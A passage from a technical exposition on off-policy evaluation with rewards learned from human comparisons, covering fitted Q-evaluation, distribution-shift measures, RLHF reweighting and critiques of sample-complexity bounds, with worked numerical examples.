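The initial weights $w_0^{(i)}$ are all 1. If several sets of weights match equally well, the method uses the set with the smallest average squared weight. The estimated policy value is the weighted sum of the logged rewards, divided by $n$.

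In the earlier example with 40 episodes, the ten records that took action a get a weight of 4, and the other 30 get 0. Seven of the ten reached the good state, so the weighted share of the good state at the second step must be 0.7. The log contains 22 visits to that state, so each gets a weight of $0.7\times40/22\approx1.27$. Each visit had a reward of 1, so the estimate is 0.7, the same as FQE's. Li and Jiang prove that the two methods always agree for finite tables and linear functions, provided the data cover every table entry or feature direction.

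With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most the sum of the remaining mismatches plus

$$V\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2(H+1)/\delta)}{n}}\;\sum_{h=0}^{H}\|w_h\|,$$

where $V$ is the largest possible total reward and $\|w_h\|$ is the root-mean-square weight. The size of the function class doesn't appear, and the analyst can compute everything in the bound. In the 40-episode example, the mismatches are zero and the bound at 95% confidence is 1.98, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 16,000 episodes.

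The guarantee doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the weights can grow exponentially with the horizon. In the example with states A and B, they grow by 20% per step, as FQE's errors do, and the root-mean-square weight rises from 1.3 at the first step to 40 at the twentieth. Some such growth is unavoidable, because evaluation can require exponentially many episodes even under concentrability if only the target policy's Q-function is realizable (a result by Jia and colleagues, cited by Tkachuk and colleagues). Completeness rules out growth from this source, and Li and Jiang also give a weaker stability condition that limits it. When neither condition holds, their bound still lets an analyst see from the weights that an estimate is unreliable.

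This method can easily use learned rewards because it chooses the weights without using rewards. Replacing the true reward with the fitted one changes the estimate by at most the sum over steps of $\|w_h\|$ times the root-mean-square reward error on the logged records. The class must still contain the true Q-function, but it need not contain the Q-function under the fitted reward. The proof also works for separate transitions at each step, as in Li and colleagues' setup, because it only compares averages over one step's records with averages over the next step's.

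## Measuring distribution shift in the transition data and the comparison data

The fitted reward and the FQE regressions are each accurate on average over their own data, not over the situations the target policy reaches. The analyst therefore faces two distribution shifts, one from the situations the behaviour policy visits to those the target policy visits, and one from the compared options to the situations the target policy visits.

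Distribution shift can be large in either the transition data or the comparison data while being small in the other. In the tutoring example, every pupil starts out stuck and the target policy opens with a hint. If the old tutor gave hints only 10% of the time, few transitions show what follows a hint. But if teachers compared hints and exercises equally often, the comparison data still cover the reward for a hint well. A tutor that gave hints 90% of the time would leave plenty of relevant transitions, but these wouldn't help estimate the reward for a hint if hints made up only 2% of the compared options.

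Distribution shift is usually easier to reduce in the comparison data than in the transition data. An analyst can describe the options that the target policy would choose and ask people to compare them, whereas collecting new transitions requires running a policy.

With language models that answer in a single step, only the comparison shift remains. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that this shift can come from the prompts as well as the responses. If a kind of prompt is three times as common in use as in the comparison data, and the new model gives a certain answer to it four times as often as the old one, that prompt and answer occur together 12 times as often in use as in the comparison data.

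### Three measures of the same shift

Let $q$ be the distribution of the data and $p$ the distribution of the target policy's visits. The maximum density ratio is the largest value of $p/q$. The chi-square divergence averages over all states and actions:

$$\chi^2(p,q)=\mathbb E_q\Big[\Big(\frac pq-1\Big)^2\Big]=\sum\frac{p^2}{q}-1.$$

The restricted chi-square divergence considers only functions $f$ in a chosen class $\mathcal Q$:

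$$\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal Q}\frac{\mathbb E_p[f]^2}{\mathbb E_q[f^2]}-1.$$

If $\mathcal Q$ contains every function, the supremum occurs at $f=p/q$, and the result is the ordinary chi-square divergence.

Suppose there are two options, with weights 0.01 and 0.99 in the data and 0.1 and 0.9 under the target policy.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | 0.1/0.01 | 10 |
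| Chi-square divergence | 0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99 − 1 | 0.82 |
| Restricted to constant functions | $c^2/c^2-1$ | 0 |

The first two results differ so much because $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $p/q$ under the target policy. The ratio is 10 for only 10% of the target policy's choices and 0.91 for the other 90%. If the errors are the same for every option, the shift makes no difference.

If an error has root-mean-square size $\varepsilon$ over the data, the chi-square divergence bounds its average under the target policy by $\sqrt{1.82}\,\varepsilon=1.35\,\varepsilon$. The maximum density ratio gives a looser bound, $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon=3.16\,\varepsilon$, but this bound also applies to the root-mean-square error under the target policy. For example, an error of 1 on the rare option and 0 on the common one has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 over the data. Under the target policy, its average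 is 0.1 and its root-mean-square size is 0.32. The chi-square divergence is enough for evaluation, which needs only the average.

The choice of measure matters more when the error falls slowly with the sample size $n$. At the rate $n^{-1/2}$, offsetting the shift takes 1.8 times as much data if the shift is measured by the chi-square divergence and 10 times as much if it is measured by the density ratio. At the rate $n^{-1/12}$, which applies to functions of smoothness 2 on a 20-dimensional surface, the factors are 36 and one million.

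The density ratio is more common in results about policy learning. For finitely many states, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a sufficient sample size of order $SH^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$, where $C^*$ is the maximum density ratio for the optimal policy. If $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data.

Li and colleagues measure each shift by summing $\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}}$ over the steps of the episode. Their final bound adds the two sums rather than multiplying them. For the old tutor, which gives hints 10% of the time in every state, $1+\chi^2$ is 10 at the first step. At the second step, the target policy is equally likely to be giving a hint to a stuck pupil or an exercise to a fluent one. These combinations make up 7.7% and 20.7% of the log, so $1+\chi^2$ is $0.25/0.077+0.25/0.207=4.5$. The square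 roots sum to 5.3, compared with 2 if there were no shift.

### Linear functions and smooth functions

For linear functions $f=\phi^\top w$, the restricted divergence has a closed form. Let $\nu=\mathbb E_p[\phi]$ be the average feature vector under the target policy and $\Sigma=\mathbb E_q[\phi\phi^\top]$ the matrix of average feature products in the data. The ratio in the definition is then

$$\frac{(\nu^\top w)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

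Substituting $u=\Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns it into $\big((\Sigma^{-1/2}\nu)^\top u\big)^2/\|u\|^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when $u$ points in the direction of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\nu$, so

$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}=\nu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\nu.$$

Duan and Wang note that an analyst can estimate this quantity reliably from data. With one indicator feature per option, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and the formula gives back the ordinary chi-square divergence. With only a constant and one number $x$ as features, it becomes

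$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}=1+\frac{(\text{mean of }x\text{ under }p-\text{mean of }x\text{ under }q)^2}{\text{variance of }x\text{ under }q}.$$

Suppose the logged pupils have test scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the target policy brings every pupil's score to 70. If no logged pupil scored 70, the maximum density ratio is infinite, but $1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}$ is only 5. The analyst fits a line to the logged scores and extends it to 70, which works only if the true function is linear.

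Li and colleagues use a class of smooth functions and neural networks. They argue that the restricted divergence can be much smaller than the density ratio, because a smooth function may have similar averages under two distributions that differ greatly in small regions. However, their definition doesn't capture this effect of smoothness. Multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves the ratio in the definition unchanged, so even a very steep function can be scaled down to satisfy their limits on derivatives without changing its ratio. Scaled-down smooth functions can approximate a multiple of $p/q$, so the supremum over the class is the same as over all functions.

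Their restricted divergence therefore equals the ordinary chi-square divergence. (This argument is new and doesn't come from a published critique.) Their bound remains valid, and the chi-square divergence can still be far below the density ratio, but smoothness doesn't reduce the divergence further. Smoothness could reduce it if the definition excluded very small functions, because a smooth function confined to a small region can't rise very high.

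### Why comparisons need their own measure

All three measures can be misleading for ordinary pairwise comparisons, which provide information only about differences in reward. Suppose people compare option A only with B, and C only with D, equally often. Each option makes up a quarter of the options shown, so the maximum density ratio is at most 4 for any policy. Yet the data provide no information about whether A is better than C. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with their zero-reward option.

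Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient for data without such an option. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r$ a candidate from the class $\mathcal G$, and $e=r^*-r$ the candidate's error. The coefficient compares the target policy with a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[(e(\tau_0)-e(\tau_1))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

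Here $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the two options in a pair. In the paper they are records of whole episodes, but the formula also applies to single responses. The denominator is the error in the reward differences that people judged, and the numerator is the error in the difference between the target policy's value and the reference value. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either error. If the target policy and the reference are the same, $C$ is zero.

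Zhan and colleagues use the coefficient to bound how many comparisons suffice to learn a policy nearly as good as the target. The numerator is signed because only undervaluing the target policy relative to the reference harms learning. For evaluation, errors in both directions matter, so the numerator needs an absolute value.

If the data source draws the two options independently and the second option's distribution serves as the reference, $C$ is at most the square root of the maximum density ratio. The example with A, B, C and D shows why independence matters. When both options come from the same distribution $q$, which is also the reference, and the class contains every function, the coefficient has an exact form:

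$$C^2=\tfrac12\chi^2(p,q).$$

The 1 in $1+\chi^2$ came from constant errors, which now cancel. The factor of one half appears because each comparison involves two options. With the weights from the table, $C$ is 0.64, far below the limit of 3.16 from the density ratio.

For linear rewards the coefficient is at most

$$C_{\text{lin}}=\sqrt{\bar x^\top\Sigma_{\text{diff}}^{-1}\,\bar x},$$

where $\bar x$ is the target policy's average feature vector minus the reference's, and $\Sigma_{\text{diff}}$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the feature differences $x$ of the compared pairs. It is finite if the compared pairs span the direction $\bar x$, even if nobody compared any of the target policy's own options.

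In the earlier example of 20 options, suppose the target policy always picks the last option and the reference always picks the first. If people compare the options in a chain, each of the 19 links contains 1/19 of the comparisons and contributes 19 to $C_{\text{lin}}^2$, for a total of 361. If they compare every option with a central one, only two links separate the first option from the last, so the total is 38. With 1,900 comparisons and nearly equal rewards, these totals give the standard errors of 0.87 and 0.28 found earlier.

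### A lower bound for learning from a fixed source

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for learning the best policy when all the compared responses come from a fixed base model. The best policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. They assume its probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities times $\exp(\theta^{*\top}\phi)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ is unknown.

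They measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary under the two policies. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the best policy is at most $C$ times the variance under the policy that supplied the responses. They then take the largest such coefficient over all sampling policies within a distance $R$ of the best one, $C_*(R)$. When the sum of absolute differences between parameters measures distance, any estimate $\hat\theta$ from $n$ comparisons satisfies, in the worst case,

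$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1\gtrsim d\,\sqrt{\frac{C_*(R)}{n}}.$$

The hard problem has one prompt and $d$ possible responses. The best policy is close to uniform, but the base model nearly always gives the same response, and each of the others has probability about $e^{-R}$. Most comparisons are therefore between two copies of the common response. Here $C_*(R)$ is of order $e^R$, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with $R$.

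This result is about learning a policy. Evaluating a fixed policy can take much less data. Suppose there are one common response and nine rare ones, and $R=7$, so the base model gives each rare response about once in 1,100 attempts. If the rewards are nearly equal, estimating one rare response's advantage over the common one with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 221,000 comparisons. Estimating the uniform policy's advantage over the base model with the same precision takes only about 20,000, because the errors for the nine rare responses partly average out.

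A learner who can collect new comparisons as it learns can reduce the number it needs. Kim and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors and constants, a fixed source requires $C_*(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for an error of $\varepsilon$. Sampling each new batch from the latest policy requires only the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C_*(R)$, because the early batches move the policy to where later comparisons are more informative. The omitted constants are large enough that this advantage is provable only for small $\varepsilon$. The upper bound for a single round contains a factor of over 2,800, before including its dependence on the dimension.

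In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, three rounds of training with fresh responses raised the length-adjusted win rate from 32% to 45%, compared with 41% for three passes over a fixed dataset. A reward model, not people, judged the training responses.

### Reweighting comparisons towards the new policy

When new comparisons are unavailable, an analyst can give more weight to the existing ones that resemble the target policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this when refitting the reward during training. If the original model $\pi^1$ produced both responses $a_w$ and $a_l$ to a prompt $s$, and the current policy is $\pi$, they multiply that comparison's loss by

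$$w=\frac{\pi(a_w\mid s)\,\pi(a_l\mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w\mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l\mid s)}.$$

The weighted loss has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on pairs drawn from $\pi$. (Using weights to estimate a policy's value directly is a different method.)

The correction is useful when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, because the best-fitting reward then depends on which responses people compared. If the class contains the true reward and the original responses cover the new policy's responses, the unweighted fit converges to the right reward differences, and weighting mainly adds variance.

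Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for the weighted fit is proportional to the largest weight. In the example with two options, the rare response has a density ratio of 10, so a pair in which both responses are rare has a weight of 100. The typical effect is milder because the average squared weight is $(1+\chi^2)^2=3.3$, which makes a weighted average over $n$ comparisons roughly as noisy as an unweighted one over $n/3.3$. Weights can become very large for long texts because the ratios multiply across words. If each of 50 words is 10% more likely under the new policy, the ratio for one response is 117, and a pair of such responses has a weight of almost 14,000.

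A small demonstration used the full weights. The actions were points in a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too few to represent the true reward everywhere. Standard training stalled, while training with reweighted refits came close to the best policy in three stages.

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. The reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses, and they later used it to measure how often each trained model's output beat a reference answer.

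| Model and task | Standard training | One reweighted refit | Two reweighted refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

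Only the first row averages several runs. These gains are weak evidence for reweighting, because the weights in the language-model experiments were nearly all close to 1. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 by mixing 10% of the new policy into the denominator, then raised it to the power 0.001. No weight could exceed 1.0023, and a pair that had become a trillion times less likely still had a weight of 0.97.

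Their method also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, by making the latest policy the reference at each refit. In a separate single-run test, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the penalty but keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and adding one reweighted refit raised it only to 68.6%. A second refit raised it to 71.7%.

In evaluation, the analyst wants the difference in reward between the target policy and a reference, as in Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. The product of two ratios instead makes the reward accurate for differences between two of the target policy's own responses, so a different weight would make more sense. If the original model is the reference, the appropriate weight is the average of the two responses' ratios. In the example with two options, using the average reduces the largest weight from 100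 to 10 and the average squared weight from 3.3 to 1.4. Both weights require the probability of each response under the model that produced it, which is usually available for language models but not for comparisons of unknown origin.

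## The guarantee for fitted Q-evaluation with a learned reward

When an analyst runs FQE with a reward fitted to comparisons, the estimate can go wrong in two ways. The fitted reward may be off, and the log may give a distorted picture of where actions lead. To separate the two, let $v^\pi(\hat r)$ be the value the target policy would have under the true transition probabilities and the fitted rewards $\hat r$. Then

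$$\hat v-v^\pi=\underbrace{v^\pi(\hat r)-v^\pi}_{\text{reward part}}+\underbrace{\hat v-v^\pi(\hat r)}_{\text{transition part}}.$$

In the earlier example with 40 episodes, action a leads to the good state with probability 0.8, but only 7 of the 10 logged attempts got there. The good state pays 1 and the bad state 0, so the true value is 0.8. Suppose the rewards fitted to the comparisons are 0.9 for the good state, 0.1 for the bad state and, correctly, 0 for the first step. FQE then returns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, an error of −0.14. With the true transition probabilities, the fitted rewards would give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the reward error contributes −0.06 and the transition error −0.08.

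More episodes alone would move the estimate towards 0.74, and more comparisons alone would move it to 0.70. The transition part is smaller here than the −0.10 found with the true rewards, because the fitted rewards of the two states differ by only 0.8, so mistaking one state for the other causes a smaller error. The two parts can also offset each other. Fitted rewards of 1 and 0.3 would give 0.79, because a reward part of +0.06 nearly cancels a transition part of −0.07, and more comparisons would then make the estimate worse. Since the parts don't always offset each other, a guarantee adds up their absolute values.

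Over $H$ steps, the reward part is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi\big[\hat r_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

so an error of 0.1 at every step shifts the value by $0.1H$. The transition part is minus the sum of the one-step errors $\mathbb E_\pi[g_h]$ from before, except that the backward step inside $g_h$ now uses $\hat r_h$. A single $g_h$ can be of order $H$, because a mistake about where an action leads affects all the rewards still to come. Transition errors can therefore add up to order $H^2$, but reward errors only to order $H$.

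### The bound and its ingredients

Theorem 4.6 of Li and colleagues bounds the average error over possible datasets:

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat v-v^\pi|\le O\Big(H\kappa_1\Big(K^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}+\sqrt{\tfrac DK}\Big)\log^{3/2}K+H(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)\,K_{HF}^{-\frac{\alpha_r}{2\alpha_r+2m}}\log^{3/2}K\Big).$$

As before, $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, $D$ is the recorded dimension, $\alpha_r$ is the smoothness of the reward, and $m$ is its number of features. The smoothness of the expected next-step value of any network in the Q-class is $\alpha$ (the paper's form of Bellman completeness). The shift $\sum_h\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}}$ is $\kappa_1$ for the transition data and $\kappa_2$ for the comparison data.

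The $O(\cdot)$ hides logarithms of $D$ and $H$ and constants that depend on the range, curvature and surface area of the data manifold. The theorem also fixes the number of nonzero weights, up to logarithms, at $K^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ for the Q-networks and $K_{HF}^{m/(2\alpha_r+m)}$ for the reward networks. The theorem's statement lists only the assumptions about the manifold and completeness, but the proof also uses those about the reward.

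Both $K$ and $K_{HF}$ count samples per step. With $H=10$, a million transitions and 1,000 comparisons per step total ten million transitions and 10,000 comparisons.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the two shifts add rather than multiply. For the old tutor that gives hints 10% of the time, $\kappa_1$ is 5.3 over two steps. Suppose teachers see the four combinations of pupil state and action equally often. At the first step, the only combination under the target policy is a hint to a stuck pupil, so $1+\chi^2=1/0.25=4$. At the second, the policy is equally likely to give a hint to a stuck pupil or an exercise to a fluent one, so $1+\chi^2=2$. Then $\kappa_2=\sqrt{4}+\sqrt{2}=3.4$, and the reward error is multiplied by $\kappa_1+\kappa_2=8.7$, compared with 18 if the shifts multiplied.

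Even without any shift, each $\kappa$ is a sum of $H$ ones, so the leading term is $H^2K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. The paper's concluding summary leaves out $\kappa_1$ and therefore gives the rate with a single $H$. The difference is large when the error falls slowly with $K$. For $d=8$ and $\alpha=2$, the error falls as $K^{-1/6}$, so doubling the horizon multiplies the required transitions per step by $4^6=4{,}096$ under the theorem and by $2^6=64$ under the summary.

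The recorded dimension $D$ appears outside a logarithm only in the term $\sqrt{D/K}$. This term shrinks quickly as $K$ grows but is not always negligible. For images of 18,000 numbers and $K=1{,}000{,}000$, it is 0.13, while $K^{-1/6}$, the term that reflects the intrinsic dimension, is 0.1. The intrinsic-dimension term becomes the larger of the two only above about 2.4 million transitions per step.

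### From two regressions to one bound

The full proof, which handles the two parts of the error separately, is in an earlier preprint by Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks*.

For the reward part, let $q_h^\pi$ be the distribution of the target policy's visits at step $h$ and $\eta_h$ the distribution of the compared options. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

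$$\mathbb E_{q_h^\pi}|\hat r_h-r_h|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(q_h^\pi,\eta_h)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\eta_h}\big[(\hat r_h-r_h)^2\big]}.$$

The theorem on reward learning bounds the second factor, and summing over the steps gives $\kappa_2K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(2\alpha_r+2m)}$, apart from logarithms.

The transition part uses the same inequality with the behaviour policy's distribution in place of $\eta_h$. The reward comes from a separate dataset, and each step has its own transitions, so $\hat r_h$ and $\hat Q_{h+1}$ are fixed functions by the time the analyst runs the regression at step $h$. A network with $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ weights can approximate a smooth target to within order $\varepsilon$. The regression targets are at most of order $H$, so noise adds a squared error of about

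$$\frac{H^2(\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}+D)}{K},$$

where $D$ enters because the first layer has to read every recorded coordinate. Setting $\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}/K$ balances the approximation error against the noise and gives $\varepsilon=K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. Taking the square root of the squared error and summing over steps then gives $H\kappa_1(K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}+\sqrt{D/K})$.

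This accounts for the whole bound except the term with $\kappa_1$ and $K_{HF}$. That term arises because the regression target includes the fitted reward.

The factor $H$ in front of the reward error is unnecessary. The proof adds the squared reward error to the noise term without multiplying it by the size of the regression targets. An $H$ appears in front of part of the reward error when the appendix collects the terms for a single step, but nothing earlier in the derivation requires it, and the last display before the conclusion has $(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)$ without it. The theorem's bound still follows, but its reward term grows as $H^2$ when the proof gives only $H$.

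A more troublesome mismatch is in the size of the reward network. The exponent in the theorem comes from a network with about $K_{HF}^{m/(\alpha_r+m)}$ weights, which balances the approximation error against the noise. But the theorem prescribes only about $K_{HF}^{m/(2\alpha_r+m)}$ weights. At that size the approximation error dominates, and the proof gives only an error of order $K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(4\alpha_r+2m)}$, the same form as the bound of Luo and colleagues. With $\alpha_r=4$ and $m=2$, the rate drops from $K_{HF}^{-1/3}$ to $K_{HF}^{-1/5}$. Using the larger network avoids this. The smaller size would be right if the approximation error entered the bound squared, as it does in ordinary regression.

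### How many comparisons match a million transitions

Li and colleagues conclude that the reward error need not dominate, even with far fewer comparisons than transitions. If the multipliers are similar, the two rates match when

$$K_{HF}=K^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}\cdot\frac{2\alpha_r+2m}{\alpha_r}}.$$

This is less than $K$ exactly when $m/\alpha_r<d/(2\alpha)$.

With $d=8$, $\alpha=2$ and $K=1{,}000{,}000$, the transition factor $K^{-1/6}$ is 0.1. The table gives the number of comparisons per step at which the reward factor is also 0.1. The last column uses the faster rate of ordinary regression, $K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(2\alpha_r+m)}$, which a sharper proof might achieve.

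| Smoothness of the reward | Dimension that counts | Comparisons, rate in the theorem | Comparisons, ordinary regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | about 320 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 billion | 1,000,000 |

The first row is the favourable case that Li and colleagues have in mind. It holds if the analyst already knows the two features or can compute them with a small network. If the analyst has to learn an arbitrary feature map on the eight-dimensional surface, the relevant dimension is 8. The theorem then requires fewer comparisons than transitions only if $\alpha_r>2\alpha$, meaning that the reward is more than twice as smooth as the dynamics. In the last row the reward is only as smooth as the dynamics, and the theorem requires 10,000 comparisons for every transition.

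The rows also imply different ways to spend a budget. Suppose an analyst in the first row's setting has a million transitions and 1,000 comparisons per step. Halving the reward factor takes 7,000 more comparisons per step, whereas halving the transition factor takes 63 million more transitions. If the multipliers were equal, it would be better to buy comparisons unless each cost over 9,000 times as much as a transition. In the second row, halving either factor takes 63 million more samples, so comparisons are worth buying only if they are about as cheap as transitions.

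The comparison with $K$ does little to explain why a modest amount of human feedback is enough to fine-tune language models, although Li and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation. When a model gives a single response to each prompt, there is no larger transition error to make the reward error small by comparison, so any explanation must rest on the reward being easy to learn in absolute terms.

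An analyst can't use these figures to determine how many samples are enough. At $H=10$ without shift, the leading term is $10^2\times0.1=10$, which is the largest possible value of a policy. Reducing it to 1 would take $10^{12}$ transitions per step, before accounting for the hidden constant and the factor $\log^{3/2}K$, which is about 51 at $K=1{,}000{,}000$.

Actual errors can be far smaller than the bound. In the CartPole experiment of Ji and colleagues, with 100 steps and 20,000 records per step, FQE with recorded rewards came within about 2 of the true value of 65, while the bound's leading term would be over 800 with $d=4$ and $\alpha=2$. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for setting a sample size.

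### A reward error measured on the wrong data

The proof has a gap where the learned reward enters the regression. At step $h$, the regression has to fit $\hat r_h + \mathcal P\hat Q_{h+1}$, where $\mathcal P\hat Q_{h+1}$ is the expected next-step value.

 The second term is smooth by assumption. The first is the output of another network and may not be, so a Q-network of the prescribed size may be unable to follow it. The appendix of Li and colleagues (equation 21) gets around this by swapping the fitted reward for the true one and paying for the difference:

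$$\inf_{f}\mathbb E_{q_h^{\pi_0}}\big[(f-\hat r_h-\mathcal P\hat Q_{h+1})^2\big]\le2\inf_{f}\mathbb E_{q_h^{\pi_0}}\big[(f-r_h-\mathcal P\hat Q_{h+1})^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E_{q_h^{\pi_0}}\big[(r_h-\hat r_h)^2\big].$$

Here $q_h^{\pi_0}$ is the distribution of the logged states and actions. The inequality is correct. But the appendix then bounds the last term with the theorem on reward learning, which limits the error only under $\eta_h$, the distribution of the compared options. No assumption connects the two distributions. (This objection and the repairs below are new checks, not published corrections.)

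A one-step example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose a hint and an exercise are both worth 0.6 for a stuck pupil, the old tutor chose each half the time, and the target policy always gives a hint. Teachers compared only hints. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward for a hint is 0.6, but the fitted reward for an exercise could be anything, say 0.9. The analyst fits Q-functions that give both actions the same value, which include the true Q-function. Least squares then values the target policy at 0.75, the average of the two fitted rewards, although the policy is worth 0.6. Both shift measures are finite and the reward error on the compared options is zero, so a bound of the theorem's form would go to zero as the log grew, while the actual error would stay at 0.15.

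The networks in the theorem are much more flexible than a single constant, so they would confine most of the error to the exercises. However, the proof doesn't bound the error that spreads to the hints.

One repair is to assume more coverage, namely that no state-action pair is more than $C$ times as common in the log as among the compared options. The mean squared reward error on the log is then at most $C$ times that on the compared options. A small chi-square divergence would not be enough, because it would bound only the average error on the log, and this step needs the mean squared error. With the stronger assumption, the reward error has the multiplier $\sqrt C\,\kappa_1+\kappa_2$, so the shift from comparisons to log multiplies the shift from log to target policy instead of only adding to it.

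In the tutoring example, 90% of the old tutor's first-step records are exercises for stuck pupils, which make up 25% of the compared options, so $C=3.6$ at that step. At the second step, $C=2.8$. Applying the factor step by step raises the multiplier from 8.7 to 12.9. An analyst who can choose what people compare could draw the options from the log, which would make $C=1$ and $\kappa_2=\kappa_1$.

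The other repair changes the algorithm and needs no extra coverage. The analyst already knows the fitted reward for every state and action, so there is no reason to estimate it again by regression. The regression can predict only the next-step value, and the analyst can add the reward afterwards:

$$\hat Q_h=\hat r_h+\hat u_h,\qquad \hat u_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(s_k,a_k)-\sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s'_k)\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s'_k,a')\Big)^2.$$

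In the one-step example there is no next-step value to predict, so the estimate is simply the fitted reward for a hint, 0.6. In general, the one-step error is now $\mathcal P\hat Q_{h+1}-\hat u_h$, which contains no error in the current reward. Ignoring logarithms, the bound becomes

$$H\kappa_1\Big(K^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}+\sqrt{\tfrac DK}\Big)+\kappa_2\,K_{HF}^{-\frac{\alpha_r}{2\alpha_r+2m}}.$$

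This guarantee needs a slightly different completeness assumption. The expected next-step value must be smooth for every sum of a reward network and a Q-network, not only for Q-networks. But the true reward no longer has to be as smooth as the dynamics, a condition the original argument needs to approximate $r_h+\mathcal P\hat Q_{h+1}$ at the stated rate.

For the tutor, the multiplier of the reward error falls to 3.4. The savings are larger over long horizons. When $H=10$, there is no shift and each step has $10^{12}$ transitions, the transition term is 1. For the favourable reward of smoothness 4 and two known features, bringing the reward term down to 1 as well takes eight million comparisons per step under the original theorem and 1,000 under the revised bound.

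### Known dynamics and discounted rewards

In a simulator, the analyst may know the transition probabilities and lack only the reward. Van der Laan and Kallus treat this case for discounted infinite-horizon problems in the supplement to their paper on weighted FQE (Theorem S3). Their result covers errors in any estimated reward, whether or not it was learned from comparisons.

The analyst draws states and actions from $\mu_\pi$, the stationary distribution of the target policy, which describes how often the policy visits each of them in the long run. Ordinary FQE on these samples needs no weights, because they already match the target policy. Let $Q_{\mathcal F}$ be the function that repeated regressions would settle on with the true reward and unlimited samples, and $\hat Q_{\mathcal F}$ the one they would settle on with the fitted reward. If the function class is closed and convex, then

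$$\|\hat Q_{\mathcal F}-Q_{\mathcal F}\|_{\mu_\pi}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\hat r-r\|_{\mu_\pi},$$

where both norms are root-mean-square errors under $\mu_\pi$.

The proof applies one more backward step to each of the two functions. The targets differ by $\hat r-r$ plus the discounted difference between the next-step values. Neither averaging over next states nor the regression can increase a root-mean-square error under the stationary distribution. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two functions, then $\Delta\le\|\hat r-r\|_{\mu_\pi}+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the result. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to the horizon and appears once, as $H$ does in the reward part above.

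If the class is linear, only the part of the reward error that the class can represent affects the estimate. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the fitted reward is 0.1 too high on half of the target policy's visits and 0.1 too low on the other half. The general bound allows an error of 1 in the Q-function. But if the class contains only constants, the errors average out in the regression and have no effect.

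The analyst also has to bound the reward error on the states and actions the target policy visits, not just on the compared options. If no state-action pair is more than $C$ times as common under $\mu_\pi$ as among the compared options, the root-mean-square reward error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt C$. With $C=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.02 on the compared options, the reward error contributes at most 0.4 to the error in the Q-function, which ranges from 0 to 10. Finite samples and the distance between $Q_{\mathcal F}$ and the true Q-function add further error.

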